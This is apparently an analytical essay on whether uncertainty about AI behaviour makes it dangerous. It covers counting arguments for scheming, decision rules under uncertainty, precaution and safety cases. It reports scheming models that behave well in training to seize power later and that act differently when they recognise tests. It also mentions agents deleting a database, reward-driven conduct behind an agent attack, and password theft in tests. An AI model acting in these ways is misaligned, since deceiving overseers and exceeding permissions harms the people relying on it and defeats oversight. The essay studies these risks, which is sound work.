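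Drugs might be the best place to test whether poorly understood technologies are more dangerous, since regulators have approved thousands of drugs with and without known mechanisms under fairly similar rules. Researchers could count how many in each group regulators later withdrew because of the harm they caused. They would have to allow for age, because older drugs tended to face weaker tests and have had more time for their dangers to emerge. The result would apply only to products that had passed their trials, and regulators may have demanded stronger evidence for drugs whose mechanism nobody could explain.

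## Does ignorance of what a system will do make it likely to be dangerous?

Nobody has made a fair count of how often poorly understood technologies go wrong, so people often argue about AI from ignorance itself. Some conclude that a system is dangerous because nobody knows what it will do, while others conclude from the same ignorance that there is no special reason to worry.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

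Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, gave the best-known version of the calmer argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He writes that when people began using printing and fossil fuels, nobody had any real idea what either would bring. The printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. People can imperfectly forecast the short-term effects of such a technology, but they can't forecast the longer-term ones. Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI. He accepts that it might destroy humanity, but calls this a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine.

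He also distrusts people who have argued themselves into alarm. Destroying is easier than creating, so a story of collapse is much easier to tell than one in which a transformed society holds together. Someone who thinks about the future for long enough will find disaster easier and easier to picture, whether or not it is likely.

Cowen expects readers to ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground. Americans have enjoyed decades of safety at home with no radical technological change, and he thinks this period is ending whatever they decide about AI. Since he expects upheaval either way, he would rather have it with AI's benefits, and he concludes that "we should take the plunge".

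### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He reduced Cowen's argument to the claim that nobody has any idea what will happen, therefore it will be fine, and called this the safe uncertainty fallacy. As a counterexample, he imagined astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People wouldn't know what it would do, but that shouldn't reassure them.

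Alexander then looks for a better argument in Cowen's post. Perhaps Cowen meant that things hardly ever kill humanity, since people have survived all of the hundred or so major inventions they have made since agriculture began. Alexander replies that about a dozen times, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human-like one, and each time it wiped out its predecessor. That history is doubtful, because some of these species coexisted for hundreds of thousands of years. But he is right that somebody has to argue for one set of precedents over another, and ignorance of what a system will do doesn't help anyone choose.

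Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures. The aliens might want to trade, study us, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus. Someone who lists 100 possibilities could give death a probability of 1%, then cut it to 0.5% by listing 200. Alexander objects that the possibilities are not equally specific or equally likely. He also rejects treating a danger as zero until someone proves it. He recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

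Alexander's two-step summary is unfair to Cowen in one respect, because it omits most of Cowen's reasons for going ahead. Cowen argues that the calm is ending anyway, that more intelligence could bring immense benefits, including help against other threats to humanity's survival, and that earlier technologies were worth their costs. His suspicion of long arguments is also partly justified. He mocks the "nine-part argument" for AI catastrophe, and if each of nine steps has an 80% chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all nine are true is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. (The total risk could still be higher, since there may be other routes to the same disaster.)

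A defender could also read Cowen as making a claim about the burden of proof. According to a summary of his position that Cowen (2023) posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. Someone can hold this view without believing that AI is safe. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying that he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world, which is also weaker than saying it won't.

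This defence works only if Cowen gives up the radical agnosticism. He predicts that AI will help with other threats, that it will prolong American power and that international agreement is out of reach. He also expects the good effects to outweigh the bad considerably. Nobody could make these forecasts if the consequences of AI were unforeseeable. His answer about the plane also overlooks that a passenger who has to fly can still ask for an inspection first. Without the agnosticism, his case is an ordinary argument from history, which readers have to weigh against the arguments on the other side.

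### Fifty per cent of what?

People who are alarmed about AI can make the opposite mistake, arguing that because nobody knows what a system will do, it will probably do something terrible. This also bases a forecast on ignorance. Few people put it so bluntly, but it is easy to assume that ignorance makes the chance of disaster substantial, perhaps 50%. Alexander recommends 50% for any statement about which one is totally uncertain, such as "are bloxors greeblic?" He doesn't apply this to AI, for which his own estimate of extinction was 33%.

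The 50% comes from the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. A well-known defect of this principle, the partition problem, is that the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

| List of outcomes | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% |
| Catastrophe; lesser harm; little effect; great benefit | 25% |
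| Catastrophe by accident; by misuse; by an AI seeking power; no catastrophe | 75% |

A person could produce all three figures in a minute without learning anything about AI. The bloxor example has the same problem. If a bloxor might be entirely red, entirely blue or entirely green, giving each colour a 50% chance adds up to 150%. Alexander's objection to the list of 100 futures therefore also applies to his rule about total uncertainty.

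A more careful division may not fix this. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a nineteenth-century puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to show why. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. Then a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is drawn at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

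- If one picks the chord's two ends at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the third of the circle opposite.
- If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2, because the point has to fall in the inner half.
- If one picks the chord's midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall inside a smaller circle with a quarter of the area.

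Each method treats all the possibilities equally, so "at random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the process that produces the chord. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make a similar point about dice. Treating the possibilities as equally likely works for the six faces because manufacturers make dice that land on each face equally often. It fails for the angles at which a die might come to rest, since dice almost never stop on a corner.

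### Counting the possible goals

The counting argument is the most influential attempt to show that not knowing what an AI will do makes it likely to be dangerous. In the version given in *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of goals, only a tiny fraction of which are compatible with human survival. Unless there is good reason to think that training strongly favours those goals, the AI will probably have a different one.

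Carlsmith discussed a more specific version in a later report, *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because it wants to gain power afterwards. On this argument, almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" schemers than other models that do well in training, so training is likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers what he calls a hazy counting argument, from which he concludes only that the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight, and he admits that it is "not especially principled".

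Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would have predicted the failure of deep learning. They cite an experiment in which a network trained on 992 worked examples of four-digit addition learned to add numbers it had not seen. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair while still getting all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those assignments give nonsense on new sums, so a counting argument would have predicted that the network would memorise its examples and fail on everything else.

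Networks that do well on their training examples and badly on others do exist, so their absence can't explain why ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained such networks. These networks did no better than chance on new examples, and many lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% right. Training evidently doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the examples. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI is very low, "perhaps 0.1% or less".

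Several readers of Belrose and Pope's essay objected in the comments that the pair had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued for counting the programs that produce each pattern of behaviour, because many more programs produce a simple pattern than a complex one. Suppose that every program is 20 bits long. A general rule for addition uses 8 bits and the other 12 can take any value, so 4,096 programs follow the rule. Suppose also that 64 nonsensical patterns fit the examples, but each uses 18 bits. That leaves 2 bits free, so each pattern has 4 programs and all 64 have 256. The nonsensical patterns outnumber the rule by 64 to 1, but the programs that follow the rule outnumber the others by 16 to 1. Counting programs correctly predicts that networks generalise, so their success at addition doesn't refute a count of this kind.

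This defence of the counting argument assumes that training favours simple programs in roughly this way. It also requires that simplicity favours bad goals. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argued that it does, because the simplest goals have nothing to do with human welfare and a sufficiently capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. He conceded that deception takes extra computation, which counts somewhat against it, and that the argument has negligible force if scheming is ruled out on other grounds.

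In reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith agreed that someone who knew nothing about training would have wrongly expected networks to memorise, but he thought this was a reasonable mistake at the time. He argued that the fact that training avoids one bad result does not show that it avoids another, unless someone can say what the two have in common. He preferred direct evidence about what training favours, which he thought would quickly outweigh any counting argument.

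Some evidence of that kind comes from a study that a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay mentioned. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and it learned to go right and ignore the coin. Both goals led to the same behaviour in training, and the program learned the wrong one, which is consistent with the counting argument. But moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem. An astronomical number of strange goals would also have fitted the new games, and the program learned none of them. A game-playing program is a weak guide to a model that knows it is in training, which is the case that worries Byrnes.

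*Counting arguments in AI safety* draws a comparison with evolution. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, very few would give it legs. Most would produce something like a blob of brain. Yet clever animals often have legs, because evolution selects for animals that can move about. Nobody knows how hard it is to find a training process that selects as reliably for AI systems that don't kill people. According to the paper, a count provides some evidence, but that evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers actually train their systems.

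That seems about right, and it counts against both extremes. A long list of bad goals can't justify near-certainty of disaster. Refuting the list isn't enough to justify 0.1% either, because an estimate that low requires positive evidence that training disfavours scheming. Belrose and Pope offer some. For example, they note that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. OpenAI and Apollo Research later found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test. This doesn't establish scheming, but it weakens the assumption that networks can't react to such cues.

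### A higher risk and a high risk

Even if poorly understood systems do go wrong more often, the risk to humanity could still be negligible, as Grace and colleagues point out. Much depends on how high the risk was to begin with.

Say that a well-understood system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and that a poorly understood one fails three times as readily. It is best to apply the factor of three to the odds, since tripling a probability of 50% would give 150%. A chance of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 99, and converting back to a probability gives:

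3 ÷ (3 + 99) ≈ 2.9%

If being poorly understood triples a system's odds of causing a disaster, a 1% risk becomes about 2.9%, and the system will still probably cause none. The same tripling of the odds turns 0.01% into 0.03% and 10% into 25%. To conclude that a system is likely to be dangerous, we therefore need an estimate of the original risk, which a comparison with better-understood systems doesn't supply. The chance of at least one disaster also rises with the number of systems. Across 100 independent systems, it is about 95% if each carries a 2.9% risk, compared with 63% if each carries 1%. An unlikely disaster can still be an unacceptable risk, since few people would board a plane with a 2.9% chance of crashing.

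A second calculation goes against the optimists. Suppose that someone has two models of how AI will develop. One implies a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the other a 20% risk, and the person can't tell which is right and gives them equal weight. The overall risk is:

(0.5 × 0.1%) + (0.5 × 20%) ≈ 10%

Someone who is uncertain which model is right would be mistaken to plan on 0.1%. That figure is so close to zero that the average depends almost entirely on the higher one. The person would have to be more than 95% confident in the reassuring model to bring the overall risk down to 1%. The equal weights in this example reflect a judgement that the evidence for the two models is about equally good, not the principle of indifference. Someone with better evidence for one model should change the weights.

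Ignorance can also make people worry about a risk for longer than they should. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, noticed that people who study existential risks tend to be most concerned about the ones that are hardest to analyse. When they first hear of a possible threat, they may reasonably give it about a 10% chance of ending in disaster by default. Suppose they do this for ten threats and then investigate nine thoroughly. If the 10% was well judged, they should expect to confirm about one and dismiss about eight. The tenth, which nobody can investigate, stays at 10% and now looks worse than most of the others, although nobody has found new evidence that it is dangerous. Its high rank is due as much to the lack of research as to the danger. Still, 10% remains the best estimate until somebody finds a way to investigate.

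### What has to be added to ignorance

If a program that nobody has examined runs on a pocket calculator, it hardly matters that nobody knows what it will do. Concluding that a program is seriously dangerous requires some reason beyond not knowing what it will do.

How dangerous an unpredictable system is likely to be depends partly on how powerful it is. Alexander's starship is frightening largely because of what he tells readers about it. A civilisation that can send a ship 100 miles long between the stars could presumably destroy one that can't. If he had said only that astronomers had noticed an unexplained dot, readers would have known less about it and been much less alarmed. Developers can measure some of an AI system's power by testing it, for example on hacking challenges.

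Another factor is the system's reach, meaning what it can affect and how many copies of it are running. The tool that wiped Jer Crane's database could do so because it had access to the live system. Reach is usually the easiest of these factors to find out, because people grant the permissions.

A system with great power and reach is still unlikely to cause harm if it acts aimlessly. A machine might have access to every computer in a bank but press keys at random. If a destructive command is 20 characters long and there are 50 keys, the chance of typing it in any given 20 keystrokes is about one in 10³⁴. Harm that takes many coordinated steps is very unlikely unless something pushes the system towards it. That push might come from training that rewards high scores however the model gets them, as it did for some of the conduct behind the attack on Hugging Face. It might also come from the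 tendency, which Yampolskiy and others expect, for agents with different final goals to seek the same resources. Experiments can support or undermine these claims about how AI systems behave.

Even if nothing pushes a system towards harm, its unpredictable behaviour is likely to be dangerous when the range of acceptable outcomes is narrow enough. Most random changes to a working program break it, because few of the possible versions work. People likewise need air, water, food and temperatures within certain limits, so a system that reshaped the Earth for purposes unrelated to them would probably kill them. But this argument assumes that the system can reshape the Earth, and that nothing about its training would lead it to leave those conditions alone. It also doesn't apply to tasks with many acceptable results, such as writing a birthday poem.

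Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combine several of these additions. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay, summarises their thesis: methods like today's will produce AI systems with preferences very different from people's, and once those systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The essay objects that Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence, and offer no theory that data could refute. Whoever is right, the thesis goes well beyond admitting ignorance, because it makes claims about what training does, how powerful the resulting systems will be and what happens when powerful systems want something different from what people want.

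A person who says that AI is dangerous therefore can't consistently say that nobody knows anything about it. The reasonable version of the worry is that developers can measure much of what a model can do, and know what access they have given it, but know much less about what it will tend to do in new situations. They know enough to see that the system could do serious harm, but not enough to be confident that it won't. That supports the assurance claim, but doesn't make the harm probable.

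### Uncertainty without a number

Some people respond to all this by refusing to give a probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where no well-founded probability can be given. A casino faces risk at the roulette table and Knightian uncertainty about whether people will still visit casinos in a century.

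The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses an example from Sherlock Holmes. Before a stakeout, Holmes says the chance of catching his suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is methodically searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. Nobody has a comparable account of how advanced AI will behave, so a precise estimate of extinction risk has no such basis.

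Someone who doesn't know what an AI system will do can still say something about how likely it is to be dangerous. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* proposed a bet, set in an imaginary world where the outcome can't affect the person betting. You receive a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone, and pay one cent if it does. Anyone who accepts must think the chance of survival is at least one in 100 billion. The post's author replied that he would avoid bets at close to even odds and grow more willing as the odds became more favourable. That position is coherent, but it amounts to having a rough range of probabilities.

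CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a way to report such a range. It advises policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The method uses two numbers. Belief is the support for the risk, and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the support against it:

plausibility = 100% − support against the risk

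If experts put the support for a risk at 10% and the support against it at 30%, the probability of the risk lies between 10% and 70%. The 60-point gap represents what they don't know. Total ignorance gives a range from 0% to 100% no matter how the outcomes are divided up, so this method avoids the partition problem. However, a very wide range may not help anyone choose between two policies.

### Why the two sides talk past each other

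Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, traces many failed conversations about AI to different habits of reporting beliefs. Ngo, an AI researcher, had debated the subject with Yudkowsky and found that they kept getting stuck on it. Some people follow what he calls inside-view norms and state the probability that their own model of the world implies, without adjusting for gaps they can't identify. Others follow Knightian norms and adjust for such gaps before they speak.

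In his example, one person says that the risk of AI catastrophe is 90%, because she has thought about it for a long time and sees hardly any paths to survival. The other replies that nobody can predict the future well enough to justify such confidence. Both get frustrated, because she wanted to discuss the paths and he wanted to hear her reasons, but they spent the conversation on whether anyone is entitled to say 90%.

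Suppose that her listener accepts that her model implies 90%, but gives it only a one in ten chance of being right, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%. His own estimate is then:

(0.1 × 90%) + (0.9 × 1%) ≈ 10%

The two could agree about everything in her model and still differ by 80 points. Ngo advises people to describe their model and to make clear whether any number they give allows for unknown gaps. If a speaker says "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", for example, the listener can question those paths.

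One of Ngo's reasons for making the adjustment is that we may be asking the wrong question. Someone who wondered 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could not have thought of computer science, which Ngo considers the right answer. He also responds to the objection that it is contradictory to estimate an uncertainty nobody can quantify. He says we can't estimate it from the model's contents, but we can look at the evidence behind the model, such as how many successful predictions it has made. By that standard, a scaling law needs only a small adjustment and a theory about the goals of a future superintelligence needs a large one.

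But adjusting for ignorance doesn't automatically make a forecast more reassuring. In the calculation above, the estimate fell to 10% mainly because the listener put the risk at 1% if her model was wrong. If he had put it at 50%, he would have arrived at 54%. Commenters on Ngo's post made this point, and one added that the disagreement with Cowen is more than a misunderstanding. Cowen's default is that civilisation has done well by letting people try things, and his opponents deny that this default applies to AI. To settle that, they would have to argue about whether AI resembles earlier technologies in the ways that made those technologies turn out well.

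### Do unknown benefits cancel unknown harms?

A system whose behaviour nobody can foresee may do unexpected good as well as unexpected harm. If there is no reason to expect one more than the other, it seems the two should cancel out, leaving only the effects people can foresee. Cowen doesn't quite argue this, but answering his question of whether we "at least get something for our trouble" requires counting the benefits. People who worry about AI often cite unforeseen dangers without asking what unforeseen cures or inventions they would give up by stopping its development.

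The claim that there is "no reason to expect one more than the other" relies on the principle of indifference again. But whether benefits and harms balance depends on facts about the system and its surroundings, which can make either outweigh the other.

In an ordinary market, the unexpected effects of products tend to be beneficial on balance, because people keep using a product that turns out to be useful and abandon one that turns out to be harmful. Aspirin, for example, was sold as a painkiller long before doctors began using it to prevent heart attacks. But this selection works only if people notice the harm, can trace it to its cause and can still stop using the product.

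Unexpected actions are more likely to do harm where something complicated already works well. Cowen says that it is easier to destroy than to create, and uses this to explain why pessimists find their stories so persuasive, but if it is also true of the world, it gives them some support. An unplanned change to a hospital's computer system is more likely to stop it working than to improve it. An AI agent that takes unexpected actions in such a system will therefore probably do more harm than good, unless its training steers it towards useful ones.

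The symmetry also fails when a loss is permanent. A gambler who stakes everything she owns on a fair coin toss, doubling her money on heads and losing it all on tails, breaks even on average. But if she does this ten times, her chance of having any money left is one in 1,024. Similarly, a good surprise from AI would leave humanity exposed to the next surprise. Extinction would rule out all later benefits, whereas a benefit that people postpone may still be available in ten years.

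Postponing also does irreversible harm. A drug that arrives late can't help the patients who died waiting for it, and if Cowen is right that AI could protect humanity from other disasters, a long delay might let one of them happen first. Comparing the harm from delaying with the harm from proceeding requires estimates of how much a delay would reduce the danger and how many people would suffer or die in the meantime, and we can't derive either estimate from our ignorance of what a system will do.

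## What should be done with a powerful system whose behaviour cannot be foreseen?

A hiker who finds an unfamiliar mushroom can reasonably think it probably won't kill him, since few species are deadly, and still refuse to eat it. Whether to take a risk depends on how likely harm is, but also on how bad it would be, what one would gain, and whether one can find out more first. Developers and governments often have to decide about AI systems under Knightian uncertainty, meaning without a well-founded probability, and the rules they might follow conflict.

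### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a company has trained a powerful model. It can deploy the model to everyone at once, deploy it in stages starting with a few customers, or delay it. The model may be safe. It may have a visible fault, which appears as soon as a few people use it, or a hidden fault, which appears only once it is in use everywhere. The payoffs below are made up and measure the effect on society as a whole:

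| Choice | Model is safe | Visible fault | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy to everyone | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Deploy in stages | +80 | −20 | −1,000 |
| Delay | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Delay costs 5 because existing problems, such as a spreading disease, get worse in the meantime.

To find the expected value of a choice, one multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. If the model has a 90% chance of being safe, an 8% chance of a visible fault and a 2% chance of a hidden one, the expected value of deploying it in stages is:

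(0.90 × 80) + (0.08 × −20) + (0.02 × −1,000) ≈ 50

Deploying to everyone scores −10, so the company should deploy in stages. But if the same 10% chance of a fault is split into 1% for a visible fault and 9% for a hidden one, staging scores about −18 and the company should delay. If the chance of a fault is only 1%, split equally between the two kinds, the company should deploy to everyone. These three guesses at the probabilities lead to three different decisions, and the company may have no good reason to prefer one guess over the others.

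The maximin rule, which needs no probabilities, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that option is delay. But ignoring probabilities has odd results. Under maximin, staging is no better than deploying to everyone, since both could end at −1,000, even though staging would catch every visible fault. A very remote possibility can also reverse the recommendation. If delay might leave humanity without help against a terrible plague, at a payoff of −2,000, maximin would require deployment even if the chance of the plague were one in a billion. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that a follower of maximin would have to turn down a good job in another city because the plane there might crash.

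John Rawls, the philosopher who made maximin famous, recommended it only when people can't rely on any probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and have other options that could have intolerable outcomes. Decisions about very powerful AI may meet the first and last conditions. Someone who expects immense benefits from AI, as Tyler Cowen does, would deny that they meet the second.

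The precautionary principle, a legal doctrine used mostly in environmental and health policy, allows regulators to act against a danger before anyone has shown that it is real. It often requires people who want to do something risky to prove that it's safe, which turns the assurance claim into a rule. In the example, a precautionary regulator would forbid both kinds of deployment for now, but could change course after seeing strong evidence that the chance of a hidden fault was one in a million. Under maximin, that evidence would make no difference, because the −1,000 would still be possible.

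### Precaution against everything, or only against ruin

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but exposes them to the disease it might have cured. Similarly, nobody has shown that delaying a powerful AI system is safe. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. He does accept a narrower form for catastrophes.

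The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors gave a similar answer in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They would apply the principle only to risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system, and would weigh other risks against their benefits. Ruin is different because earlier benefits cannot make up for it, and because even a tiny chance of it becomes large if people take it often enough. If each new model carried a 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 1,000 of them would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

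This answers Sunstein as long as delay doesn't threaten ruin. If AI could prevent an engineered pandemic that would otherwise end civilisation, the principle would forbid both delay and deployment, and people would have to compare probabilities again. Someone also has to decide which risks count as ruinous. Taleb and his co-authors included genetically modified crops but not nuclear power, because they expected the damage from a reactor accident to stay local. Many scientists reject their view of the crops. Among AI incidents, neither the loss of Jer Crane's database nor the break-in at Hugging Face was ruinous, so the principle covers very few AI products on sale today. It applies mainly to future systems that could do irreversible harm on a very large scale, and people disagree about how close those are.

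### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked precaution more directly in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people become safer by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. A society that allows only "trial without error" can't try anything, because nobody knows beforehand how a trial will turn out. It also keeps the hazards that new inventions would have reduced. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), he and the anthropologist Mary Douglas had warned that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to people who are less used to coping with it.

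The history of aviation supports Wildavsky's view. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight and killed 56 people. Investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue, and engineers around the world built stronger aircraft as a result. AI developers have also learned from their mistakes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company learned from the Hugging Face incident not to rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

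Nobody can learn by trial and error from an irreversible catastrophe, but people can sometimes learn about large errors from small ones, if the small ones come first and resemble the large ones. For example, a model that steals passwords during a test gives its developers a useful warning. They would get no such warning from a schemer, which would behave well until it was powerful enough for its misbehaviour to succeed.

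David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act autonomously. He wants AI companies to have overlapping safeguards like those at nuclear power plants and busy airports. His examples partly support Wildavsky, because nuclear plants and airports adopted many of those safeguards because of past accidents. But a fault in an AI model is present in all its copies, whereas a reactor accident was never likely to spread to every other reactor.

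Before starting a trial, people should limit how much damage it can do. If they can't, they need evidence from another source, such as theory or safer experiments.

### Acting before the evidence is in

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give regulators a reason to act early that is not limited to risks of ruin. They treat AI systems, together with the people and networks that use them, as complex systems in which a small fault can set off a cascade. The harm from waiting therefore often multiplies, they argue, while the losses from caution only add up. This is their reply to critics who say the precautionary principle fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up the gains from new technology.

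If a faulty trading tool harms one firm on the first day and the number of firms harmed doubles every day, it has harmed 1,024 after ten doublings. If extra checks cost the same amount every day, ten days of checks cost only ten times as much as one day. Kolt and colleagues compare intervening in such cases to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread, when people know least about it. The case for strong intervention can therefore become weaker as the evidence improves.

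Kolt and colleagues draw three lessons for regulation. First, governments need the money and staff to intervene early and on a large scale. This may mean using automated oversight despite its faults, since people can't check every copy of a widely used system. Second, governments should be able to revise their rules as they learn more, and Kolt and colleagues think broad standards may suit this better than detailed rules that try to cover every possible case. Third, regulators should act on less evidence than they usually demand. For example, they could tighten a safety standard after seeing interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, instead of waiting for the final report. Kolt and colleagues also criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk as harm that is actual or "reasonably foreseeable", which leaves out harm that nobody can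 foresee.

Their argument depends on harm that spreads. At Hugging Face, one agent's message drew hundreds of others into an attack within days, but the company ended it by shutting the agents out. A fault in a tool with no connection to other systems may never spread. Caution can also cause losses that multiply, if the delayed system would have sped up research that led to further research. Kolt and colleagues advise regulators to look at how closely an AI system is connected to others, but leave the thresholds for later work.

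### What a developer would have to show

In some industries where failures can kill many people, companies meet the burden of proof with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The argument doesn't have to show that nothing can go wrong. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

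*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make that a model is safe. The model may be unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able, control measures may be strong enough to stop it. If they might fail, there may be good evidence that the model wouldn't try. For much more powerful systems, developers might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved trustworthy. The first two arguments require little knowledge of the model's inner workings. Crane's supplier could have argued that its tool was safe for his database simply by showing that it had no permission to delete anything.

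An online guide also called *Safety Cases* adds an "understanding" case, in which researchers analyse a model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. Nobody can yet do this for a large model.

OpenAI adopted the idea for training on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. These documents would cover how the training and its graders discourage misconduct and how the company contains and monitors the model. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a colleague must then look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent. The training team must answer it, and the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the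 run. After a serious incident, the company would investigate the cause and publish its findings.

None of this requires a complete explanation of the model. The amount of understanding required should depend on what the system could do if the rest of the argument were wrong. Good test results are enough for a customer-service tool that can't issue refunds. For a model that could break into well-defended servers, a developer should also be able to predict its conduct in situations unlike those in its training. Outside testers could choose the situations, and the developer could state in advance how often the model would break a given rule. A developer whose forecasts repeatedly came true would have shown useful understanding, even without knowing what every feature in the network does. Before July 2026, OpenAI would probably have failed such a test on how its agents respond to impossible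 tasks.

### Can anyone meet the standard?

Critics object that no developer could meet a serious standard, and that demanding one therefore amounts to a ban. Aviation rules show how difficult meeting one would be. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. Aircraft makers manage without such tests because they understand the parts well enough to calculate how often combinations of them will fail. AI developers can't make that calculation for their systems. OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues also find significant limitations in the safety cases proposed so far for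 alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what people want.

Even a developer who followed all of OpenAI's guidelines might miss something. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He worries partly that they rely on listing risks, and a list can include only dangers somebody has thought of.

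A safety case covers a system in a particular context, so a developer who can't make the case for one context can choose a safer one. OpenAI did roughly this in October 2026, when it resumed training its most capable models without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company will keep the restriction until it considers its safeguards adequate. Requiring a safety case therefore doesn't ban training, although it does forbid some ways of doing it. If a developer can't make a convincing case in any context, then nobody can currently vouch for the system, which is a reason for caution and not a defect in the requirement.

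This reply is sound, but it leaves open who decides what risk is acceptable. A company that judges its own safety case has an obvious interest in approving it, and much of the risk falls on outsiders who never agreed to it. thezvi suggests that some expected damage to others would be tolerable if the company could easily pay for it and did, but that unlimited damage would not be. His distinction resembles the one Taleb and his co-authors make between ordinary risks and ruin.

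Outside reviewers could reduce the conflict of interest. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, and thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. thezvi approves of the choice of reviewers but thinks the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to give outsiders the same access as employees.

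The burden of proof also became an issue in court in late September, when Florida's attorney general asked a judge to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. The motion, which thezvi quotes, argues that OpenAI admits to providing a service "without fully knowing how it works". It adds that OpenAI itself considers the technology a threat to human survival, so the argument doesn't rest on ignorance alone.

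### Pauses and releases in 2026

OpenAI's decisions in August resembled staged deployment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it used smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Testing on smaller runs first was a sensible and inexpensive way to learn this, provided that the faults of a large run also appear in small ones.

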